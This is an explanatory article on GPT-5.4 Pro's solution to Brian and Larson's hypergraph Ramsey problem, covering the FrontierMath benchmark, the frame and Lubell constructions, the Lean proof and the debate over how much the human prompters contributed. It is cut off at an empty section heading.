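# How mathematicians and the press received GPT-5.4 Pro's Ramsey hypergraph result

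## The problem, the benchmark and the announcement of March 2026

In March 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join any number of points. The problem belongs to Ramsey theory, the study of how large a structure can grow before some pattern becomes unavoidable. The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson raised it in 2019 and tried several times to solve it, without success. Epoch had included it in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems for testing AI systems, and it was the first problem in the collection that Epoch credited an AI with solving.

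People who followed the news disagreed mainly about how much of the work the model had done by itself and whether the problem was worth solving. Both disputes depend a good deal on what the problem was, how Epoch chose it and who gave it to the model.

### Hypergraphs, partitions and H(n)

A hypergraph consists of a set of points, called vertices, and a collection of subsets of them, called edges. An edge can contain any number of vertices, whereas in an ordinary graph every edge joins two.

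A partition of size n in a hypergraph consists of n vertices and a set of edges such that each of those vertices lies in exactly one of those edges. Brian and Larson (2019), in *Choosing Between Incompatible Ideals*, defined H(n) as the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have if every vertex lies in some edge and no partition is larger than n. Without the condition that every vertex lies in some edge, there would be no largest number, because one could keep adding vertices that lie in no edge.

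The case n = 2 can be worked out by hand with three vertices and the edges {1,2} and {1,3}. Picking either edge alone gives a partition of size 2. Picking both puts vertex 1 in two edges, so it no longer counts, and vertices 2 and 3 again give size 2. No partition is larger than 2, so H(2) is at least 3.

Four vertices are not possible. Suppose a hypergraph has no partition larger than 2, and we remove edges one at a time for as long as every vertex stays covered. Each remaining edge must contain a vertex that is in no other remaining edge, since otherwise we could remove it too. These vertices form a partition, so at most two edges remain. If only one remains, it contains every vertex and has at most 2. If two remain, let a be the number of vertices in just one of them and b the number in both. Picking both edges gives a partition of size a, so a ≤ 2. Picking either edge alone gives a partition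 as large as that edge, so each edge has at most 2 vertices, and together a + 2b ≤ 4. Adding the two inequalities gives 2a + 2b ≤ 6, so there are at most 3 vertices. Therefore H(2) = 3.

Brian and Larson's general upper bound is the same argument on a larger scale. Every way of picking edges yields an inequality, because the resulting partition cannot exceed n. They add these inequalities with suitable weights (the reciprocals of a row of Pascal's triangle), and nearly everything cancels, leaving

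H(n) ≤ n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which for large n is about n ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The question came from the study of infinite series. Brian had shown that for any three conditionally convergent series (series with a finite sum only because their positive and negative terms offset each other), one can choose a single set of positions so that the terms in those positions add up to plus or minus infinity in all three. An example of Nazarov's shows that this can fail for four series. Brian and Larson asked how many series are needed to guarantee that a single set of positions works for some n of them, and proved that H(n−1) + 1 are always enough.

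### The bounds of 2019

To prove a lower bound on H(n), mathematicians have to exhibit large hypergraphs without large partitions. Brian and Larson built theirs from trees. The tree for n begins with a trunk of ⌊n/2⌋ vertices in a line, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. At the top, the trunk splits into two smaller trees built the same way, one for ⌊n/2⌋ and one for ⌊(n+1)/2⌋. The edges of the hypergraph are the paths from the root to the tips.

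For n = 2, the trunk is a single vertex with two tips above it, which is the earlier example with edges {1,2} and {1,3}. For n = 4, the trunk has two vertices and carries two copies of that three-vertex tree, giving eight vertices and four edges: {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5}, {1,2,6,7} and {1,2,6,8}. Picking one edge gives a partition of size 4. If one picks two or more, the trunk vertices no longer count, because every edge contains them. Each of the two upper trees can then contribute at most 2 vertices, so the total is still at most 4.

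Counting the vertices of these trees gives the sequence that Epoch later asked AI systems to beat:

k_1 = 1; for even n = 2m, k_n = m + 2k_m; for larger odd n = 2m + 1, k_n = m + k_m + k_(m+1).

So H(n) ≥ k_n for every n. The sequence k_n begins 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 13 and grows like ½ n log₂ n. Since ½ log₂ n is about 0.72 ln n, the upper bound is in the long run about 39 per cent higher than the lower one. The table rounds the upper bound down because H(n) is a whole number.

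| n | Lower bound k_n | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| 15 | 43 | 49 | 6 |
| 20 | 60 | 71 | 11 |
| 100 | 416 | 518 | 102 |

The upper and lower bounds agree up to n = 4, which settles the value of H(n) in those cases. At n = 6 they allow either 13 or 14, and Brian and Larson found two hypergraphs with 14 vertices. A reader can verify each one by checking 64 selections of edges. Brian and Larson therefore knew in 2019 that their trees were not always the best possible.

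One better example helps little for large n, though. If the 14-vertex hypergraph replaces the 13-vertex tree in the recursion, the gain is one vertex at n = 6, two at n = 12, four at n = 24, and so on, always n/6. But k_n grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, so the percentage gain shrinks toward zero. A percentage gain that lasts for all n requires a better way of combining the pieces.

Epoch AI's announcement, *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, describes the problem as a conjecture from the 2019 paper. The conjecture in that paper's section on lower bounds is stronger than the task Epoch set. Brian and Larson conjectured that H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n), where the last term is an error that becomes negligible beside n log n. They thought the upper bound had the right leading term and their own trees fell short by a factor approaching 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Epoch asked only for a construction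 that beat k_n by some fixed factor above 1. An improvement of one per cent for all large n would have been enough, and would have left the conjecture open. GPT-5.4 Pro's construction also reaches the conjectured leading term, according to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a public repository with a version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

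Epoch launched the benchmark on 27 January 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI in math*) as a pilot with 14 problems and a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By then, AI systems had solved several Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A public website lists them, and many people use them to test AI models. According to the launch article, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, these successes were hard to interpret because it was unclear whether the problems were significant and how hard anyone had tried to solve them. The new benchmark was meant to settle both questions in advance. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research, estimated how many colleagues had seriously attempted them, and rated how much a solution would matter.

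That rating, the problem's notability, has four levels. The launch article illustrated each:

- Moderately interesting: constructing graphs that raise the lower bound for a particular family of Ramsey numbers.
- Solid result: constructing a family of algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points, in a setting where nobody had one.
- Major advance: finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, a case of a basic question in number theory.
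- Breakthrough: an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that a single crossing change undoes it.

In the January pilot, contributors' own ratings set the level of each problem, and Brian put the hypergraph problem on the lowest. By July 2026, Epoch had written definitions for the levels, which appear in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed problems for inclusion. That month, Epoch removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark, judging it not notable enough even for the lowest level.

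Every problem must also have solutions that can be checked by a program, which Epoch calls a verifier. Having people read AI-written proofs in ordinary mathematical prose would be slow and error-prone, and Epoch did not trust AI systems to read them. The rule favours questions that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, tilts the collection towards combinatorics and number theory, and excludes work that aims to build a theory.

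Hypergraphs fit the rule well. Given a hypergraph with 20 edges, a computer can run through all of the about one million selections of edges and count how many vertices lie in exactly one selected edge in each. Finding a good hypergraph is much harder than checking one. For problems that require a construction for every n, the verifier runs the submitted algorithm on a set of test values for which nobody has a construction. Epoch AI describes a pass as strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but it is not a proof, so a mathematician still has to examine the argument.

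Epoch AI set the task in three versions, whose wording survives in an archived copy of its *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. The warm-up asked for a hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges and no partition larger than 20. The limit on edges makes checking quick and doesn't reduce the number of vertices a construction can have, because by the pruning argument used above for n = 2, a hypergraph with no partition larger than 20 never needs more than 20 edges. Constructions with 64 vertices were already known, so the warm-up mainly tested whether a model understood the question. The single challenge raised the minimum to 66 vertices, for which no construction was known.

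The full problem instead required a general method, in the form of a Python function that takes n and prints a hypergraph with at least c × k_n vertices and no partition larger than n, for some constant c above 1. The improvement could fail for small n but had to hold by n = 15, where k_n is 43 and the upper bound is 49, so the hypergraph needed at least 44 vertices there. For n up to 100, the function had to finish within ten minutes on an ordinary laptop.

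A solution to the full problem does not necessarily solve the single challenge. The construction in *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* yields 65 vertices at n = 20, five more than Brian and Larson's tree but one fewer than the single challenge required. When Epoch says that the problem is solved, it means the full problem.

In January, Epoch also listed circumstances that would make an AI solution less impressive, to forestall complaints that it had changed its standards afterwards. A human collaborator might supply the main idea, or an older result that the contributors had missed might contain most of the answer. A company might use a month of supercomputer time on a search. A verifier might accept something its author never intended. AI systems might also be unusually good at problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch planned to remove solved problems from the benchmark,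 since a later model could look up the published answer.

Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems, and the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath*, lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far. OpenAI also funded the creation of an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Tiers 1–4, whose problems have known solutions. Epoch alone owns Open Problems and develops it independently.

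### From failed attempts to the announcement

Models did poorly on the problems at launch. Epoch AI had tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think through their ordinary web apps. It found that they often tried numerical optimisation where a new idea was probably necessary, or identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it. Epoch AI lists all three versions of the hypergraph problem, including the warm-up, as unsolved by GPT-5.2 Pro.

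GPT-5.4 Pro did no better at first. Epoch AI, which had access to the model before its release, reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that it had solved none of the open problems. On one of them it had made some new observations, but the problem's author had expected observations of that kind and thought them fairly uninteresting. Within weeks, two outsiders used the same model to produce a complete solution. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single failure does not establish that it cannot solve a problem.

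On 5 March Epoch withdrew a different problem from the benchmark because it had concluded that no solution to that problem would amount to a publishable result. An AI-generated solution to it already existed, so if the problem had stayed in, the hypergraph solution that Epoch later announced as the "first" would have been the second.

The two outsiders were Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at the University of Cambridge with a special interest in number theory. According to a profile in Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, he became interested in AI mathematics in November 2025, when a start-up's system partly solved an Erdős problem. By early December he had solved an Erdős problem without AI, and he then began working online with Price, whom the profile calls a hobbyist mathematician. The first problem they seemed to have solved with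 ChatGPT turned out to have been solved already. Within weeks they had an AI proof of Erdős problem 728, which was still open, though the proof's arguments resembled earlier work.

Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, an April 2026 article about a later Erdős proof that Price obtained from GPT-5.4 Pro. Price and Barreto had started by trying randomly picked problems on a free version of ChatGPT, until an AI researcher gave each of them a Pro subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, which covers the same April proof, reports that Barreto was about to join OpenAI's AI for Science team. Anyone who quotes Barreto on what the model can do should mention this tie to OpenAI.

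In March, Barreto and Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the hypergraph problem and prompted it until it produced a solution. Geby Jaff elicited another shortly afterwards. Epoch AI congratulates Jaff in one sentence of the announcement, without mentioning Jaff's background or method.

Brian, an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, was the person best placed to judge the solution, because he had contributed the problem to the benchmark and written the 2019 paper with Larson. He confirmed that the solution was correct, called it exciting, and planned to write it up for publication, with Barreto and Price free to join as coauthors. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* includes Brian's comments and links to the model's write-up and the full transcript of the conversation, so that outsiders could see what Barreto and Price had typed.

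Epoch then announced the solution, on 23 March 2026 according to a site that reposted the announcement. Epoch AI's March newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is consistent with that date. It lists the solution among the month's events and puts GPT-5.4's record on the older FrontierMath benchmark "earlier in March". By the time of the announcement Epoch had finished its scaffold, the software that gives a model the task, tools and a budget and then checks its answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the standard version of GPT-5.4 had also each solved the problem in the scaffold at least once.

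## What the model proved and what mathematicians said of it

Epoch had asked only for a fixed percentage improvement on k_n, the 2019 lower bound. GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer improved it by just under 2 per cent. Barreto and Price then pointed the model to the 2019 paper and asked how much the constant could be improved. It produced a family of constructions that proves Brian and Larson's conjecture that the upper bound has the right leading term. The favourable view of the result rests mostly on this mathematics. Brian, the only specialist Epoch quotes, praised it, and the details of the proof largely support his praise.

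### Frames and substitution

Brian and Larson built large hypergraphs by joining two smaller ones and adding a trunk, a set of vertices that lie in every edge of both. In the transcript that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro generalises this step by joining several smaller hypergraphs, or blocks, and adding vertices shared by particular groups of blocks. A vertex shared by blocks 1 and 3 lies in every edge of those two blocks and in no edge of any other block.

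Each block has a capacity, a number that none of its partitions exceeds. The goal is to add as many shared vertices as possible while keeping every partition of the whole within the sum of the capacities. Suppose someone selects edges from the combined hypergraph. A vertex counts towards the partition if it lies in exactly one selected edge, so the total depends on how many selected edges come from each block:

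- A block with two or more selected edges contributes at most its capacity in vertices of its own. None of the vertices it shares with other blocks count, because each of them lies in at least two selected edges.
- A block with one selected edge also contributes at most its capacity. A vertex that it shares counts only if the other blocks sharing that vertex have no selected edges.
- A block with no selected edges contributes nothing of its own, which leaves its capacity free for shared vertices.

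So the total stays within the limit as long as the shared vertices that count never outnumber the free capacity. The model calls an arrangement of shared vertices a frame if it passes this test for every possible selection. By the model's substitution theorem, putting any hypergraphs of the right capacities into the blocks of a frame produces a hypergraph with no partition larger than the sum of those capacities.

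The test depends only on the frame and the capacities, so the insides of the blocks don't matter. Since the result is again a hypergraph of known capacity, it can serve as a block in a larger one, and this step can be repeated.

For two blocks of capacities a and b, the best frame has min(a, b) vertices shared by both. This gives

H(a + b) ≥ H(a) + H(b) + min(a, b).

If a and b are the two halves of n, rounded where necessary, this is the recursion for k_n. Using two blocks at every step gives Brian and Larson's trees.

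### Why four blocks beat two

GPT-5.4 Pro made its first improvement by joining four blocks at once. Brian and Larson's tree for n = 12 has four blocks of capacity 3, so no partition of the whole may exceed 12. All four blocks share a trunk of 6 vertices. Above the trunk, blocks 1 and 2 share 3 more vertices and blocks 3 and 4 share another 3, for a total of 12 shared vertices.

The model's frame has 13 shared vertices: one for each of the six pairs of blocks, one for each of the four triples, and three common to all four blocks. The table compares the two frames for selections that take a single edge from some of the blocks and none from the rest. The second column gives the free capacity, the largest number of shared vertices that may count.

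| Blocks with one selected edge | Free capacity | Shared vertices that count in the tree | Shared vertices that count in the model's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree falls short in the second row. Blocks 1 and 2 share all the same vertices, so an edge from each block covers all those vertices twice, and six units of capacity go unused. The frame treats all pairs of blocks alike and always uses the full capacity. With five-vertex trees as the blocks, the frame gives 33 vertices in total and the tree gives 32.

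For totals that are not multiples of 12, the model added a few extra shared vertices, chosen separately for each remainder. At n = 15 the blocks have capacities 3, 4, 4 and 4 and contain 5, 8, 8 and 8 vertices. With 15 shared vertices the total is 44, one more than k_15 and the number that Epoch's task required. At n = 6 the method yields 14 vertices, the true value of H(6), which Brian and Larson had reached only through isolated examples. The method is not always optimal, since at n = 7 it yields 16 and H(7) is 17. Lauren Ostrea, an undergraduate, established that value in 2022 with an overnight computer search.

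To show that the improvement persists as n grows, the model compared its vertex count with k_n for every n from 15 to 59. The smallest ratio was 57/56, at n = 32, where the model had 114 vertices and k_n is 112. From n = 60 onwards, every block has a capacity of at least 15, so each block exceeds its own k by at least that factor. The shared vertices add about 13n/12, compared with about n from two levels of the tree. By induction, the ratio never drops below 57/56.

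The ratio slowly approaches 13/12, a gain of 8.3 per cent, as n grows. At n = 1,024, the four-block recursion gives 6,457 vertices, about 5 per cent more than the tree's 6,144. The upper bound at that n is 7,689.

### Lubell frames and the conjecture

The frame with 13 shared vertices is one case of a general rule, which the model found when asked to push the constant higher. Let there be t blocks, each of capacity m, so that n = tm. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The rule gives every group of s blocks, for s from 2 to t,

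m / C(t − 1, s − 1)

shared vertices. With t = 4 and m = 3 this comes to 1 for each pair, 1 for each triple and 3 for the group of all four, as before. With t = 2 it is Brian and Larson's trunk.

*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* calls these Lubell frames, presumably after David Lubell, who used the same kind of weights (reciprocals of binomial coefficients) in a short 1966 proof of a theorem about families of sets.

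There are C(t, s) groups of s blocks, and C(t, s) / C(t − 1, s − 1) = t/s, so the groups of size s have n/s shared vertices in total. Summing over s from 2 to t gives n(h_t − 1) shared vertices, where h_t = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t.

It remains to check that so many vertices don't break the limit. Suppose one selects a single edge from each of i blocks and none from the other r = t − i. A shared vertex counts if its group contains exactly one of the i blocks, together with some number j of the other r. The number of such vertices is

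m · i · [C(r, 1)/C(t − 1, 1) + C(r, 2)/C(t − 1, 2) + … + C(r, r)/C(t − 1, r)].

The sum in brackets equals r/i by a standard identity, so the whole expression equals mr, the free capacity. If some blocks have two or more selected edges, fewer shared vertices count, so the total is below the limit.

So whenever the numbers involved are whole,

H(n) ≥ t · H(n/t) + (h_t − 1)n.

One can apply this again to the blocks, then to the blocks inside them, until they are too small to divide. Each level adds about (h_t − 1)n vertices. Each level also divides the block size by t, so there are about log₂ n / log₂ t levels. This gives the model's second main result, for any fixed t of at least 2:

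H(n) ≥ ((h_t − 1) / log₂ t) · n log₂ n − O_t(n).

The last term is an error of at most a constant times n, where the constant depends on t. It also covers values of n that do not divide evenly.

The coefficient in front of n log₂ n rises with t:

| Blocks, t | h_t | Coefficient of n log₂ n | Limiting ratio to k_n | Smallest n with whole-number weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2 |
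| 4 | 2.083 | 0.542 | 1.083 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.929 | 0.581 | 1.161 | 2,520 |
| 20 | 3.598 | 0.601 | 1.202 | 232,792,560 |
| 100 | 5.187 | 0.630 | 1.261 | about 7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| t → ∞ | – | 0.693 | 1.386 | – |

For large t, h_t is close to ln t + 0.577, so (h_t − 1)/ln t tends to 1. In the table's units, the coefficient tends to ln 2, about 0.693. Since n log₂ n times ln 2 is n ln n, a large enough t brings the lower bound as close as one likes to n ln n. Together with the upper bound from 2019, this shows that H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1, as Brian and Larson conjectured, and that H(n)/k_n tends to 2 ln 2, about 1.386. The upper bound rules out any further improvement to the leading term.

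The last column of the table shows how hard this limit is to approach. With ten blocks, the weights are whole numbers only when n is a multiple of 2,520. With a hundred blocks, the coefficient reaches 91 per cent of its limit, but the hypergraphs are far too large for anyone to write down.

### What it gives for small n

At sizes that a computer can handle, the more useful result is the other one in the Lean repository:

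H(n) ≥ (26/25) k_n for every n ≥ 15.

This improves the constant from 1.018, in the model's first answer, to 1.04. At n = 15, the new bound is 26/25 of 43, or 44.72, and H(n) is a whole number, so H(15) is at least 45. Before the problem was solved, Brian used the same case in the problem statement for Epoch AI to show that brute force was hopeless. Brian calculated that searching for a 45-vertex hypergraph at n = 15 would take around 10¹³⁸ years, even for a machine that checked 10¹⁸ candidates a second.

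At n = 20 the gain looks much smaller. The tree gives 60 vertices, and the four-block recursion in GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer gives 62. Jacob Page, a master's student at Brian's university, had found a different construction in a 2021 thesis that gives 64. Page's method matches or beats k_n at every n from 15 to 30, but for large n the advantage is only a term of roughly the size of log n. Later in the conversation the model searched by computer for better ways of combining frames for n from 15 to 25, and told Barreto and Price that the results were the best it had found, not necessarily the best possible.

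The construction in *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* reaches 65, only one more than Page's, so this case alone shows little change since 2021. The advance is that the percentage gain persists for every larger n and that its limit is now known.

### Brian's comment

Brian's published comment is five sentences long, and most of it refers to specific features of the proof.

Brian wrote on Epoch AI's problem page that the solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction". In the earlier problem statement, Brian had called the proof of the lower bound "somewhat coarse and inefficient" and gave this as one reason to expect that the lower bound would be easier to improve than the upper bound. Brian didn't identify the inefficiency, but the table's row for blocks 1 and 2 shows a good candidate. If one selects an edge from each of two neighbouring blocks in the tree for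 n = 12, the partition has at most 6 vertices, although 12 are allowed. A Lubell frame wastes nothing when one selects at most one edge per block, whichever blocks the edges come from.

The comment adds that the solution "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction", and the resemblance can be stated precisely. In Brian and Larson's upper-bound proof, the inequalities that come from leaving out j edges have weight 1/C(n − 1, j), and the cancellation depends on an identity about sums of ratios of binomial coefficients. Each row of Pascal's triangle is symmetric, and reversing the row and replacing n with t turns their identity into the one GPT-5.4 Pro used to check its frames.

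The numbers of vertices match too. The inequalities in the upper-bound proof can all be equalities only if n vertices lie in exactly one edge, n/2 in exactly two, n/3 in exactly three, and so on. This is usually impossible. For n = 3, one and a half vertices would have to lie in exactly two edges, for a total of 5.5, and H(3) is 5. A Lubell frame has the same proportions, with n/2 vertices shared by two blocks and n/3 by three, but its blocks are large enough for the fractions to become whole numbers. It then repeats the pattern inside each block. The model's construction is close to what one would get by looking for a hypergraph that makes the 2019 proof as tight as possible.

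Brian had "previously wondered if the AI's approach might be possible", but found that it seemed hard to work out, so the general idea had occurred to at least one person before the model used it. Brian did not say how far the attempt had gone, or whether it had included joining many blocks at once. The remark suggests that the missing piece was the right number of shared vertices for each group of blocks. Those numbers can be checked in a few lines once proposed, but they are not obvious from the two-block construction.

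Brian's earlier problem statement had reported a consensus, apparently among the few mathematicians who had followed the question, that better bounds in either direction would need "some kind of conceptual breakthrough". After seeing the solution, Brian called it exciting and said that the approach "works out perfectly", but did not call it a breakthrough. The first statement can be used to argue that the model had a new idea, and the second that it carried out a known idea well. The proof itself supports a view in between. Joining smaller hypergraphs to make larger ones was already the method used in 2019, and weights like Lubell's have been familiar in combinatorics for decades. Combining the two settled a conjecture that Brian and Larson had failed to prove.

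Brian also called the match between the lower and upper bounds "quite good for Ramsey-theoretic problems", where the known bounds are often very far apart. The best-known example is the diagonal Ramsey number, the smallest number of party guests that guarantees k people who all know one another or k who are all strangers. From 1947 until 2023, its best lower and upper bounds grew roughly like 1.41 to the power k and 4 to the power k. The ratio of the two bounds for H(n) now tends to 1. The smaller terms are still unsettled, since the upper bound exceeds n ln n by about 0.577n and the model's theorem does not determine whether H(n) does. Exact values are known only up to n = 7. Brian's remaining question was why the construction works so well.

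### Other mathematicians

Epoch quotes no mathematician other than Brian on the solution, either on the problem page or in the announcement. Several others had reason to be interested. Larson coauthored the conjecture and kept corresponding with Brian about it. The acknowledgments in the 2019 paper credit Louis DeBiasio for thoughts on H(n) in particular. Brian also names Jörg Brendle and Tristan van der Vlugt in his problem statement as people who had worked on or discussed related questions. Epoch's material doesn't show whether any of them share Brian's enthusiasm for the proof.

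Some remarks by better-known people could be mistaken for comments on the hypergraph result. Barreto praised a "creative step" by GPT-5.4 Pro that human mathematicians had overlooked, but The Decoder reports that the praise was for the Erdős proof of April 2026. Terence Tao's comments on that proof don't apply to the hypergraph result either. Thomas Bloom, a University of Manchester mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, wrote for Epoch AI that the benchmark's problems are "all at least reasonably difficult", but he was describing the whole collection, which no longer includes the hypergraph problem.

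That leaves only Brian's expert opinion. Few people could judge more reliably than Brian whether the proof is correct and whether it removes the obstacle that had stopped earlier attempts. But Brian posed the question, spent years on it, and plans to publish the solution, so Brian's interest in the result is weaker evidence of how other mathematicians would see it. A specialist in extremal combinatorics with no stake in the problem might recognise the weights at once and regard the proof as a good exercise, or might be surprised that they fit so neatly.

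### The proof in Lean

Math, Inc., a company that develops AI for formalising mathematics, or rewriting proofs so that a computer can check them, responded by publishing about 6,300 lines of Lean code for the hypergraph problem. Its system, Gauss, had already produced a complete formal version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, to the surprise of its developers, according to Scientific American. The repository's README does not mention whether Gauss wrote the hypergraph code.

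Math, Inc. worked from the report that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote at the end of the conversation, when Barreto and Price asked for a self-contained account detailed enough for journal reviewers. According to the README for *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, one file defines hypergraphs, partitions, H(n) and k_n, a second proves the substitution theorem, a third contains the bound with 26/25, and a fourth covers the Lubell frames and their behaviour for large n. The repository also includes a Python program that generates the hypergraphs, as Epoch's task required.

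The Lean proof is stronger evidence of correctness than a pass from Epoch's verifier because it covers every n from 15 upwards. It also removes the risk that Brian overlooked a gap in the long prose argument. A person still has to check that the definitions in the first file match what Brian and Larson meant, but they are short, and anyone who understands the question can do this.

The formalisation is harder to interpret as a sign of interest. A decade ago, 6,300 lines of Lean would have meant that people had spent months on the result. A company that builds formalisation software may have spent far less effort, and a recent AI proof with a public transcript is an obvious test case for such software.

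The repository leaves out the 2019 upper bound. Lean has checked that H(n)/k_n eventually stays above any number smaller than 2 ln 2. Proving that the ratio tends to 2 ln 2, and that H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1, also requires the upper bound, which Brian and Larson, who made the conjecture, published in the *European Journal of Combinatorics* in 2021. The proof of the full conjecture therefore combines a machine-checked lower bound with an upper bound proved in a conventional paper.

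## Whether the model did the work itself

The Lean proof shows that the lower bound is correct, but not how GPT-5.4 Pro found it. Some readers in March 2026 suspected that the model had done less than Epoch's announcement implied. They thought the users might have steered it to the answer, or that it might have tried every possibility, only recombined known ideas, or had the answer in its training data.

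These objections come from ordinary readers, in a comment under Epoch's newsletter and a long thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter described themselves as a researcher, but nobody in the thread claimed to have worked on H(n).

### Steering by the users

The newsletter reader wrote that two "engineers/mathematicians" and the problem's author had "miraculously managed to find the right prompt/response sequence", and concluded that "we are deep into Clever Hans territory". Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A psychologist found that it was reacting to its questioners' small, unconscious movements and failed when they didn't know the answer. On Hacker News, another reader complained that with AI and mathematics "the details about human involvement are always hazy". Someone replied that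 Epoch's post linked to a transcript of the whole conversation.

The comparison with the horse fails because Barreto and Price had no answer to give away. Nobody knew a construction that beat k_n by a constant factor. There is also no sign that Brian took part in the conversation. But people can steer a model without knowing the answer, by suggesting methods or pointing out mistakes until it produces a good attempt.

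The transcript that Epoch AI published contains at least four messages from the users. In the first, they told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet and called the task a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions". They then restated Epoch's full problem and ended with a reminder that the argument might need creative elements. The message suggested no method and didn't mention the 2019 paper.

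GPT-5.4 Pro solved the full problem in its first reply, without any earlier exchanges in this conversation.

The wording of the first message may still have helped. Earlier models had sometimes stopped working on a problem once they identified it as open, and Barreto and Price did not say that this one was. They asked the model to "show" the improvement, as in a textbook exercise, and ruled out the search that could have led it to Epoch's problem page. They had evidently learned how to get the model to make a serious attempt, but they gave it no mathematical idea.

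The users' later messages contributed more. In the second, they asked how the new bound grows for large n, and the model answered without proposing to go further. In the third, they linked the paper by Brian and Larson, noted a conjecture "that we can do even better with the constant", and asked how high the model could push it. The model replied with the Lubell frames, which settled the conjecture. In the last message, they asked for the written report.

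The third message is the best evidence of steering in the transcript. In it, the users told the model that a better constant probably existed and linked a paper whose upper-bound proof uses weights like those in the Lubell frames. The model's four-block frame was already one case of the general rule, but the model had shown no sign of looking for that rule before the users asked. A supervisor who gives a student the right paper and asks whether the bound can go higher has contributed something, even if the student does all the mathematics. The case for the model's independence is therefore stronger for the constant-factor improvement, which Epoch had asked for, than for the conjecture.

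Epoch classified the hypergraph problem as solved by AI. Epoch says that until September 2026 it used that label only for results that a model had obtained completely autonomously. In August, for example, it credited humans with solving the benchmark's problem about the Mathieu group M23 because one of the authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch relies heavily on what the people involved say about who did what. In the hypergraph case, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* calls Barreto and Price "prompters", and Brian refers in his comment to "the AI's approach".

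Brian's offer of coauthorship is weak evidence that the two supplied some of the mathematics, because Epoch AI also promises joint publication rights to any company that buys access to a verifier and finds a solution with it, regardless of who or what came up with the ideas.

Another Hacker News reader objected that the achievement meant something only because people had posed the problem and verified the result. Someone replied that this was like ordinary collaboration between researchers, which seems fair. Brian and Larson also proved the upper bound and conjectured the answer, but the model could still have found the new construction by itself.

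### Repeat runs without the users

Running the models without users is a better test of steering, and Epoch AI did this with its scaffold. It reports four runs for each of six models. The labels "xhigh" and "max" refer to settings that let a model reason for longer.

| Model | Runs that solved the problem, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 |
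| Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

Models from three companies produced five solutions, so it is very unlikely that Barreto and Price's prompting was essential. The prompt on Epoch's problem page does not encourage the model to be creative, and the only mathematical help it gives is the formula for k_n.

Four runs reveal little about any single model. A model that solves the problem a quarter of the time would still fail all four about 32 per cent of the time, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model is incapable. For a model with two successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. These runs are therefore not a sound basis for ranking GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6.

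Epoch included the three older models to find out which model was the first that could solve the problem. Together, the older models failed all 12 of their runs, while the three newer ones succeeded in 5 of 12. If every run had had the same chance of success, all five solutions would have come from the newer models only about 2 per cent of the time. The ability was probably new, or at least much more common, in the models of early 2026. Epoch could not date the change more precisely for Google's models because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available to test.

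Results on open problems can vary a lot between attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on a later Epoch benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. Astra resolved one problem in all six attempts, another in two of four, and two more in one of three.

To succeed in the hypergraph runs, a model had to write a program that passed Epoch's verifier. Epoch did not check whether the other models could also prove that their constructions work for every n, so nobody knows whether they could have matched GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, let alone settled the conjecture. Epoch also ran the standard version of GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4 Pro, so there is no measured success rate on this problem for the model credited with the result. The only results for GPT-5.4 Pro are a failure in Epoch's earlier test and the success that Barreto and Price obtained.

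### Exhaustive search

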